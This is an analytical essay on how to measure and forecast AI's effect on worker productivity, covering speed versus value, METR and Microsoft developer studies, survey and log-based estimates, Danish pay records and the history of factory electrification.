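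The more AI changes the relative speeds of tasks, the further apart the bounds are. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. An engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between the two goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. Her old tasks would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 67%. Her new tasks would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%. By METR's formula, value rises 124%. A headline writer could use any of these three figures for the same day's work.

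The ordering holds only if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and if the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each task and divides her time to get the most value. METR warns that real workers don't meet these conditions. They act on the speed-up they perceive, which may be wrong, and they may spend time on a tool now because they expect to benefit later. Either behavior can reverse the ordering.

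For example, suppose the engineer expects next year's AI to be good at slide decks and starts using AI to make them now so that she will be ready. A deck takes her an hour by hand and currently takes 75 minutes with AI. In one day, she spends five hours making four decks and three hours writing six pull requests, all with AI. The same work would take ten hours without AI, so her uplift on her new tasks is 25%, below the 33% she would get on her old ones. Lena in the previous section is in the same position, and a survey of her current work would understate what AI can do for her.

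### Tasks that were not worth doing before

Suppose an analyst would spend up to five hours on her most useful report, three on the next, two on the third and an hour and a half on the fourth. By hand a report takes four hours, so she writes one. With AI it takes one hour, so she writes four. AI saves her three hours on the first report, which she would have written anyway. The other three would have taken 12 hours by hand, but she gains only the difference between the most time she would spend on each and the hour it takes with AI, which is two hours, one hour and half an hour. Her total gain is 6.5 hours. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes this sum as the area under a demand curve, with time in place of money.

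The hours AI appears to save can far exceed the value it adds. If an app takes 40 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and its owner would have spent at most two hours on it, the app counts as 39 hours saved, but the owner gains the equivalent of only one. Cunningham and Whitfill call such things "Cadillac tasks", by analogy with a luxury car that someone buys only because its price has fallen to that of an ordinary one. One of them began building personal apps only when Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt, which is evidence that the apps were worth little to him compared with the effort they used to take.

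Cadillac tasks, which people would not do without AI, seem to be common among heavy users. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided this by the time each person spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, work that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Anthropic's employees estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they would not have done without it.

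METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because the judge tended to estimate longer times than the staff did. The ratios also cover only the part of the day that people spend with the agent. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and then sits in meetings for four hours is 2.5 times as fast over the whole day. The amount of AI work in an hour of use also varies, since the person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once.

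Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent. In the second quarter of 2025, on 2% of their working days, they produced code that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI. A year later the share was 8%. No one could have written that much code by hand in a day, so AI probably increased output. But Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

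### How easily people shift their time

The size of the gap between speed and value depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift time towards a task when it becomes cheaper relative to others. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the gain in output when AI speeds up one part of the work:

y′/y = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

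Here y is output before AI and y′ is output after it, from the same number of hours. s is the share of time the worker spent on the task before AI, β is the speed-up on that task, and ε is the elasticity. If ε is 0, the worker needs the tasks done in fixed proportions, so the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit her output. If ε is 1, she spends the same share of her time on the faster task and produces β times as much of it. If ε is above 1, she shifts time towards that task. The formula is undefined at ε = 1, but its limit there is y′/y = β^s.

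Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the gain multiplied by the activity's share of the total. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, makes little difference when the gain is small. Someone who becomes 10% faster at half her work produces 4.8% more if ε is 0 and 5.0% more if ε is 2. Forecasters like Hulten's theorem because they can use it without estimating how people will rearrange their work.

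Many AI speed-ups are far too large for the theorem to apply. Forecasters often extend it to large changes by multiplying the share by the logarithm of the speed-up, but this assumes that ε is 1. The table shows Cunningham's results for a fivefold speed-up on 10% of a worker's time.

| Elasticity of substitution | Extra output if the 10% is measured before AI | Extra output if the 10% is measured after AI |
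|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

Surveys and usage logs record time shares after AI arrived, so the right-hand column applies to them. Suppose a worker now spends one hour of a ten-hour day on the faster task. If she has kept the same mix of work, that task used to take five hours and the whole day's work would have taken 14, so her output has risen by 40%. If ε is 2, she has moved time towards the task, and by the formula below it took up only about 2% of her time before AI. Most of the work she now does on it is extra and lower in value, so she gains much less.

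A forecaster who knows the time share after AI (s₁) can recover the share before it (s₀), if the elasticity is known:

s₀ / (1 − s₀) = s₁ / (1 − s₁) × β^(1−ε)

The same equation gives the elasticity, ε, when a task's share of work time is known both before and after AI. If a fivefold speed-up raised a task from 10% of someone's time to 20%, ε would be about 1.5 and the gain in output about 26%. This is a strong reason to ask workers how they spent their time before AI as well as now, though their memories of the earlier period become less reliable every year. Kwa (2026) applies the formula to AI researchers and argues that the amount people produce is a better guide to value than their speed, because it reflects how they chose to reallocate their time.

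A constant elasticity can still mislead when a task was hardly worth doing before. Cunningham imagines a way of turning lead into gold that cuts the price of gold by 99%. Based on its old spending, a household that bought almost no gold seems to gain almost nothing. If it then spends 1% of its income on golden objects, it seems to have become twice as rich, because its current purchases would have taken roughly double its income at the old gold price. Its actual gain is golden taps in place of steel ones. No single elasticity describes this, because people would start using gold only below a certain price.

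### From hours assisted to a speed-up

According to the Harvard tracker, workers used AI for 6.3% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and saved 2.2%. For every 100 hours worked, they used AI for 6.3 hours and would have needed another 2.2 hours to do the same work without it. The assisted work would therefore have taken 8.5 hours without AI, so workers did it about 1.35 times as fast (8.5/6.3). The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives a similar estimate from 2024 data, with workers 33% more productive in each hour they used AI.

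The tracker asks about the work people did last week, including any tasks they took on because of AI. Its 2.2% therefore measures uplift on new tasks, which in METR's ordering is an upper bound on the rise in value. Cunningham's formula suggests how far below that bound the rise might be. With a speed-up of 1.35 and an after-AI share of 6.3%, workers produce 2.2% more if ε is 0, 1.9% more if it is 1 and 1.7% more if it is 2. Over this range, substitution lowers the average worker's gain by at most half a percentage point, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the survey.

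It would matter much more for some workers than for the average one. The 9% of workers who account for most of the savings in the Northeastern survey are more likely to be doing Cadillac tasks. The tracker's top bracket, "more than four hours", happens to reduce this problem somewhat, because the owner of the 39-hour app can't choose anything higher.

The speed-up of 1.35 also describes only the hours in which people already use AI, and it may be smaller in the hours they add next. The St. Louis Fed's data for late 2024 suggest that it is. Workers in computing and mathematical jobs used AI in nearly 12% of their hours and saved 2.5%, a speed-up of about 1.2, while personal service workers used it in 1.3% of their hours and saved 0.4%, a speed-up of about 1.3. Across occupations, an extra 10 percentage points of assisted hours came with only 1.7 points of extra savings, half of what the 2026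 average would predict. The four-hour bracket accounts for some of this, since heavy users reach it more often, and the researchers later revised their 2024 figures. Still, a forecaster who expects assisted hours to double should assume that savings will less than double, unless the tools improve.

Finally, the 1.35 is only as good as workers' guesses about their own speed, which the next section tests.

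### What technical workers say about speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed organisations. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent working without AI an employer would need to replace them. The median increases in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

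The gain in speed was larger than the gain in value, as the theory predicts for people who have shifted toward tasks that AI makes quick. METR had expected a wider gap. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work has gone 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 30 × 0.1), even if nobody needed the website.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. Developers in its early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result best, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and concluded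 that both were exaggerating. Two others described abilities that METR doubted AI agents had. One did seem to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of output more than its value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

The gap between this survey and the tracker is very large. A 30% gain is 12 hours in a 40-hour week, which the tracker could not record even if it were real. Computing workers' savings of 2.5% in late 2024 are less than a tenth of that gain. METR's respondents use AI much more than the average person in their occupations, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. METR's doubts suggest that its respondents' estimates are too high.

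Other surveys suggest that people do more kinds of work with AI as well as working faster. Among about 9,700 Claude users surveyed by Anthropic (2026), 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in quality. Wider scope can mean valuable work that used to be out of reach, or more Cadillac tasks. Anthropic also estimated the value of Claude Code tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings, and found that the typical task's value rose by about 25% over seven months. But freelance prices reflect what paying customers thought the work was worth. They overstate its value to users who would never have hired a freelancer, just as uplift on new tasks overstates value, though the trend may still be informative.

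### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

The best-known forecast from usage logs started with 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai in 2025. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by 80%. Anthropic matched the conversations to the government's list of occupational tasks, weighted each task by its share of work time and wages, and added up the gains using Hulten's theorem. It assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. The forecast was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, if everyone adopts the AI of 2025 within that time.

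METR calculates a total gain of roughly 17%. People regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work by wages, and 0.11 × ln 5 is about 0.177. METR thinks this figure is more likely too high, although the weights come from jobs as they were before AI, which should make it a measure of old tasks and, if anything, too low.

The main problem is that each entry on the government's list covers many different jobs, such as preparing both memos and invoices. Claude may write a particular memo five times as fast as a secretary would, but she may have asked for it only because AI made it quick to produce, while most of her other documents take as long as before. Anthropic applied the fivefold speed-up to everything under the entry. METR points out that if people shift enough towards the memos AI does well, even an enormous speed-up in the logs is compatible with almost no gain in value.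 People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to speed up most.

Anthropic also acknowledged that conversations don't show the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work afterward. In January 2026 it tried to account for unreliable answers by multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate. That cut the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for chat users and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Allowing for substitution between the tasks in a job gave 0.7 to 0.9 points at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points at 1.5. These corrections don't address METR's objection, because they still assume that every job under an entry speeds up equally.

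The estimate also depends heavily on which tasks are included. When Anthropic moved to a sample of a million conversations, including every task that appeared in at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimated gain to about 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic used a higher threshold, which reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points.

Workers' own answers are the best check on the fivefold speed-up. If they worked five times as fast during the 6.3 hours out of every 100 they spend with AI, the same work would have taken 31.5 hours without it, a saving of about 25%, but they report saving only 2.2%. The four-hour bracket could account for some of the difference, and chat logs don't include the time workers spend reading and fixing the answers. Still, a gap of more than ten times is hard to explain unless the logs greatly overstate how much AI speeds up ordinary work.

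### Time saved at home

At home, people can spend the time AI saves them as they like. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used web browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. People who adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers predicted adoption from each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites whose content a chatbot can replace were more likely to adopt it. The researchers then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 for about 43,000 households.

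Adopters' time on productive sites, such as those for education and job hunting, did not change, even counting their time on ChatGPT. Their time on leisure sites rose about 4.5 times. Most visits to ChatGPT came during productive browsing, and adopters spent a smaller share of their time on search engines and a larger share on games, so they apparently were not using ChatGPT for entertainment.

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76% to 176% more efficient. They could not observe what people got done, so they inferred this range from a model. The model uses rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how households normally split extra time online between productive tasks and leisure. Adopters spent more time online but no more of it on productive tasks, and the researchers attribute this departure from the normal split to people finishing the same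 tasks faster.

The direction of the effects is plausible, but their estimated sizes are not very convincing. A one-standard-deviation increase in a household's predicted chance of adopting raised adoption by only 2.5 percentage points and leisure browsing by about 4%. The method attributes the whole 4% to those few extra adopters, which turns a small difference into a 4.5-fold increase. If these households were shifting even slightly towards games or video for another reason, the estimate would be far too high. Their browsing did not differ from other households' in the year before ChatGPT, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

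Productive browsing stayed flat, so the extra leisure came from time the data do not cover, such as time on phones, watching television or away from screens. Some of it may be leisure that people only moved from one device to another. If the gain is real, it makes people better off without adding to GDP, since they don't sell the time they save on tasks like job applications. It should therefore count in a forecast of AI's total value to people but not in a forecast of economic output.

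## Do early users and early experiments represent later ones?

Existing estimates describe today's users and tools. Some of next year's users will be different people, and nearly all users will have better tools. If the people who gain most from AI adopt it first, today's average gain overstates what later users will gain. But today's users also have to work out how to use AI, with weaker models than later users will have, so the average may instead be too low.

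### Who takes up a new tool first

An invented example shows both effects. Suppose AI could save workers in an occupation between zero and four hours a week, with workers spread evenly over that range. Using it takes each of them three hours a week of learning, checking and getting permission, so only the quarter who would save more than three hours adopt it. Later that time falls to one hour, and then a better model raises everyone's potential saving by half.

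| Stage | Cost per user | Share who use AI | Average saving before costs | Average saving after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 hours | 25% | 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Lower cost | 1 hour | 75% | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Lower cost and better model | 1 hour | 83% | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

Between the first two stages, the average gross saving falls by an hour because the newcomers have less to gain, although nobody saves less than before. Over the same period, the average net saving triples. By the last stage, the average worker, including those who don't use AI, saves 2.9 hours gross and 2.1 net. A forecaster who applied the early users' gross saving of 3.5 hours to the whole workforce would have guessed too high, and one who applied their net saving of half an hour would have guessed about a quarter of the actual net figure.

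In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published the classic study of how profit decides who adopts early. He collected yearly figures on the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to each state, and to districts within states:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + b×t))

P is the share of corn land under hybrids in year t, K is the adoption ceiling, b is the speed of the rise and a sets when the rise starts. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years. Iowa's b was about 1, so its farmers covered that range in a little over four years. In the South the rise started later, was slower and seemed to be heading for a lower ceiling.

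Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so a farmer on rich Iowa land gained more bushels per acre than a farmer on poor land in Alabama. Seed companies also bred for the largest and most profitable markets first, so suitable seed reached the South later. Anyone who took Iowa's early profits as typical would have overestimated what hybrids offered the South.

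But the same curves also led Griliches to set some ceilings on adoption too low. When Robert Dixon refitted them in 1980 with later data, he found that hybrids had spread to nearly all the corn land in almost every state. Griliches agreed that a ceiling can rise as the seed improves.

Tavneet Suri's 2011 study of hybrid maize in Kenya followed about 1,200 households from 1997 to 2004. Hybrid seed had been on sale there for decades and raised average yields a great deal, yet many farmers did not plant it and others kept switching back and forth. Comparing the yields of users and non-users would have mixed the effect of the seed with the effects of skill and soil, so Suri used each household's history of planting and harvests to estimate the effect of hybrids on different groups.

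Farmers who always planted hybrids gained from them. Those who switched in and out gained roughly nothing, which explains why they switched so readily. A small group that never planted hybrids had the most to gain, but they tended to live far from suppliers, which made the seed expensive to get. The early adopters were therefore the farmers whose gains exceeded their costs, and they were not always those with the most to gain.

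AI seems to follow Suri's pattern more closely than the simple version in which those who gain most adopt first. In most of the controlled studies that Imas reviews in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, less experienced people benefit most. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 15% on average. The gain was 30% to 35% for less experienced agents and almost nothing for the best ones. Yet in everyday use, higher-paid and better-educated workers use AI more. Experimenters choose who gets the tool and usually explain how to use it, whereas people outside a trial need access, confidence and often their employer's consent. Less experienced workers may have less of all three.

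For those workers, the average among today's users may understate what AI could do without the obstacles. But the studies do not all agree. In a study of 640 small business owners in Kenya, those with stronger businesses earned about 15% more with an AI adviser, while those with weaker businesses did 8% to 10% worse. A later section covers manufacturers that lost by adopting AI. Forecasters should ask why non-users haven't adopted AI. If the reason is cost, the next users may gain as much as the first ones or more, but if AI does not suit their work, they will gain less.

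### Experienced developers in 2025

METR's 2025 trial is the most widely quoted evidence that AI can slow people down, but its participants were very unlike typical AI users. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* studied 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

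Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, most of which took two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Developers earned $150 an hour and completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, producing more code or splitting one job into several could not inflate the measured benefit of AI.

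Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their completion times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. METR checked 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works. The slowdown was larger on the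 tasks that developers knew best.

Two of the five causes, the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects, would be missing from much ordinary programming. A junior developer starting a small new project has neither, and METR said its results were compatible with large gains in such a setting. It also suspected that developers who rely heavily on AI might be less willing to join a study that takes it away half the time. In effect, the trial sampled people with unusually little to gain from AI, so it was a poor guide to the average programmer even in 2025.

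The 19% slowdown is also a fairly imprecise average. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced it from the public data but got 24% by averaging the same tasks a different way. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo found that the data fit anything from 3% to 82% of tasks going faster with AI. If the true figure is high, developers could have turned the average loss into a gain by learning which tasks those were and using AI only on them, without any improvement in the tools.

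### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% for the ten returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result on its own shows that AI made people faster. The change since the first trial is stronger evidence. Judging by the published intervals, a swing as large as the one from +19% to −18% would happen by chance only about once in 40 times if the two samples were independent. But the ten who came back were not a random sample of the original 16.

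The more serious problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One said it would be painful to spend 20 hours on something AI could finish in two.

The coin toss makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but the trial doesn't measure AI's effect on the tasks they hold back. Suppose AI cuts the time on submitted tasks by 6%, and developers hold back a fifth of their work, measured by the time it would take without AI. If AI would halve the time on that fifth, the true average saving is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50% = 14.8%, more than twice what the trial measures. Developers who refuse to take part also bias the result downward if they are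 the ones AI helps most.

Some developers who submitted tasks did not complete the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If people give up on the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the ones they finish without it are easier, which makes AI look slower by comparison. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off more people. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

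METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the speed-up for these developers. This depends on the developers being right about where AI helps, and in the first trial they were badly wrong on average. They may also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work more pleasant, even when it is no faster. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which shows strong attachment but doesn't measure speed.

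The trial's data suggest that developers have some idea which tasks AI will speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. The tasks that developers held back probably had even higher expected gains, so the trial very likely underestimates the speed-up. But a gap of six percentage points gives little support to the idea that including those tasks would have shown an enormous speed-up. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much faster.

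In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot that avoids the refusals because every participant gets AI. Participants had eight working hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

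This is a comparison of two AI models, so it cannot show how either compares with working by hand. The task also has a clear numerical score, which makes it better suited to an AI agent than most office work. The comparison is mainly useful to forecasters because it shows how quickly an uplift figure can go out of date. METR used Opus 4.6 to process its survey in spring 2026, so a careful measurement made with that model could have become far too low for this kind of work within the same year.

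### Habits that one person can change

Most workers are not programmers, and the largest experiment on office work found that AI changed some habits quickly and others not at all. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The researchers tracked what people did in those programs for six months.

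Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without it, an average that includes many who hardly used the tool. For people who used it in more than half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* quotes the better-known figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 6,000 workers and reported a saving of three hours, or 25%.

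The researchers used the random assignment to estimate the 3.6 hours, because regular users may differ from other workers in ways that would make a direct comparison misleading. In effect, they divided the 1.3 hours by the extra share of workers who became regular users because of the licence, which must have been a little over a third (1.3/3.6 is 0.36). The method assumes that people who used Copilot only occasionally saved no time. If they saved some, the regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

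Workers' time in meetings did not change significantly, even though they used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. They finished documents 5% to 25% faster but did not write significantly more of them. A worker can decide alone to let AI summarise a long email thread, but can only leave a meeting half an hour early, or replace it with an AI summary, if everyone else in it agrees.

A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), suggests another reason why time spent in meetings has not fallen. If transcripts and summaries make meetings more useful, people may hold more of them or move more work into them, which would cancel any time saved. In that case meeting time may never fall, but meetings will be worth more, whereas the first explanation implies that meeting time will fall once organisations agree on new rules.

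During the trial, the typical worker had only one close colleague with a licence, so teams had little chance to change together. But workers with more licensed colleagues did not behave very differently. Dillon and colleagues conclude that giving a team the same tool is not enough, and that changing who does what takes time and effort from the whole institution. A worker's firm predicted Copilot use far better than the worker's earlier habits did. On average, workers used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest.

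Both selection effects are present in this trial. The firms had volunteered to try a new product and chose which employees to enter, so they may have picked enthusiasts. Even among these employees, the share using Copilot in a given week peaked at 55% soon after the start and settled at about 37%. But they were using the first release, at a time when few people had any experience with AI at work. The trial's estimate of Copilot's email saving could therefore be too high for the average employee of 2024 and too low for the average employee of 2026.

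The same obstacle appeared in coding two years later, with much more capable tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed programming work at 718 firms as they adopted AI assistants and then AI agents. Both tools made coding more productive, but the gains only partly reached the firms' software output. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. A programmer can write more code on her own, but she can't make her colleagues review it faster.

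### Coding agents at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two AI agents that run from the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses records for tens of thousands of engineers, including those who never used the tools. Most studies of AI coding lack this comparison group because their data cover only people who leave a trace of using AI.

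The researchers studied engineers who had used either agent in the week of 5 January. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on the engineers' own history and the output of colleagues who never used them. Over the next four months, the early users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in October 2025, before the real one, and found no effect.

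The gain fell from 29% in February to 20% in March and April, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size. In contrast, an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that faded in the second month and had vanished by the third. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who cite that study, suggest that the newer tools may be better and that the earlier average fell as less keen developers joined. If ten keen users gain 40% each and 40 others later gain 10% each, the average drops from 40% to 16% although nobody's gain has faded. The January group avoids this problem because nobody could join it later.

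Everyone in that group had still chosen to start in the first week and already merged code regularly. The 24% is therefore an estimate for early, active users, and Microsoft could not expect the same gain from giving the agents to everyone else. It also measures the number of pull requests, not their value or quality, in months when many technology companies were encouraging heavy use of AI.

In the adoption records, engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI if people around them already used it. Their odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager had used it in the past two weeks as when none had. Engineers may have been imitating their colleagues, or similar people may work in the same part of the company. Those who already used an older version of Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the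 new tool but less likely to keep using it. The number of people who have tried a tool can therefore be a poor guide to how many will keep using it.

Junior engineers had about 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, but among those who used the agents, juniors' output rose more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the people who gain most adopt first. The larger rise for juniors is consistent with studies that find larger gains for less experienced workers. However, the juniors who didn't try the tool might gain less than those who did, and some of the rise may come from new staff settling into their jobs.

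### Danish pay records

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested whether early AI use affects pay and hours. Imas summarises the 2026 version of their study, which links surveys on AI use to official records for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect. In firms that provided both a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI for work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

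Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings, hours and wages changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT launched. Comparing changes instead of levels matters because people who adopt AI may already earn more. The study found no effect on any of the three, and its confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2% two years after the launch. Workplaces that encouraged AI use did not hire or employ people differently.

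This is strong evidence against a large early effect on pay, but not against a small one. American workers reported saving 1.4% of their hours in the last quarter of 2024. If Danish workers had saved as much and employers had passed all of it on in pay, the effect would still be below the 2% limit. Pay can also lag behind output for years, and if AI raised pay for users and non-users alike, a comparison between them would not show the increase.

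About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, and the share was 17% in firms that actively promoted AI. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved, but they were too few to affect the average. People usually change occupation for better pay, so AI did not necessarily cause the faster growth.

### Which results lasted a year

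The 2025 finding that AI slowed experienced developers by 19% on familiar code was sound for that year's tools but a poor guide to 2026. The returning developers were probably faster with AI by the end of 2025, and by spring 2026 the 19% figure was out of date because most of them no longer used the tools it was measured on. The finding that Cursor's gain disappeared was a similarly poor guide to command-line agents, whose gain lasted longer.

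The Copilot study's distinction between what one worker can change alone and what needs colleagues' agreement has held up better. The 3.6-hour figure applies to the software of 2023 and 2024, but the same distinction appeared in code review in 2026. A better model does not remove the need for agreement, and may make it a bigger obstacle by increasing the amount of code to review.

It is less clear whether workers still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR knows of only one study that measured both beliefs and actual speed in the same people, its own trial from early 2025. Since then, users may have become better at judging AI's effect on their speed, or the tools may have improved enough to make users' earlier estimates accurate.

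No one has yet tested the other two results this way. The Danish records run to December 2024, so they cover chatbots but not agents. The Microsoft study ended in April 2026, just before the company told most of its engineers to switch from Claude Code to Copilot CLI, and four months is too short to show a slow decline.

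## What did early data on electricity and computers show?

No study of AI at work covers more than four years, so nobody can yet compare early AI forecasts with the long-run outcome, as economic historians can for electricity and computers. In both cases, productivity growth stayed slow for years while the technology spread. Some of the weak early results for those technologies were accurate, so this history only partly supports people who expect large gains from AI and often cite it as a reason not to worry about weak early results.

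### One engine, one shaft

Until late in the 19th century, most factories had a single source of power, such as a steam engine or a water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how that power reached the machines. The engine or wheel turned a "line shaft" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. When the engine or the line shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

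Electricity probably drove factory machinery for the first time in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so the factory floor did not change. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Manufacturers saw electricity as a convenient way to bring power to the building from a distant river or coal depot.

In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. A workshop could now stop its motor when it had no work, and its shafts could point in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company took advantage of this in 1897 by building a factory with six wings, set at right angles to the main building, that belts from a central shaft could hardly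 have reached. But the machines in each workshop still had to line up along a shaft.

Unit drive, which put a separate motor on every machine, removed this last constraint. Each machine needed only a wire for power, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and material no longer had to travel back and forth. With no shafts or belts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor, and the building was brighter and cleaner. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could now be lighter, single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Owners who put motors on the machines in old multi-storey factories got only some of these benefits.

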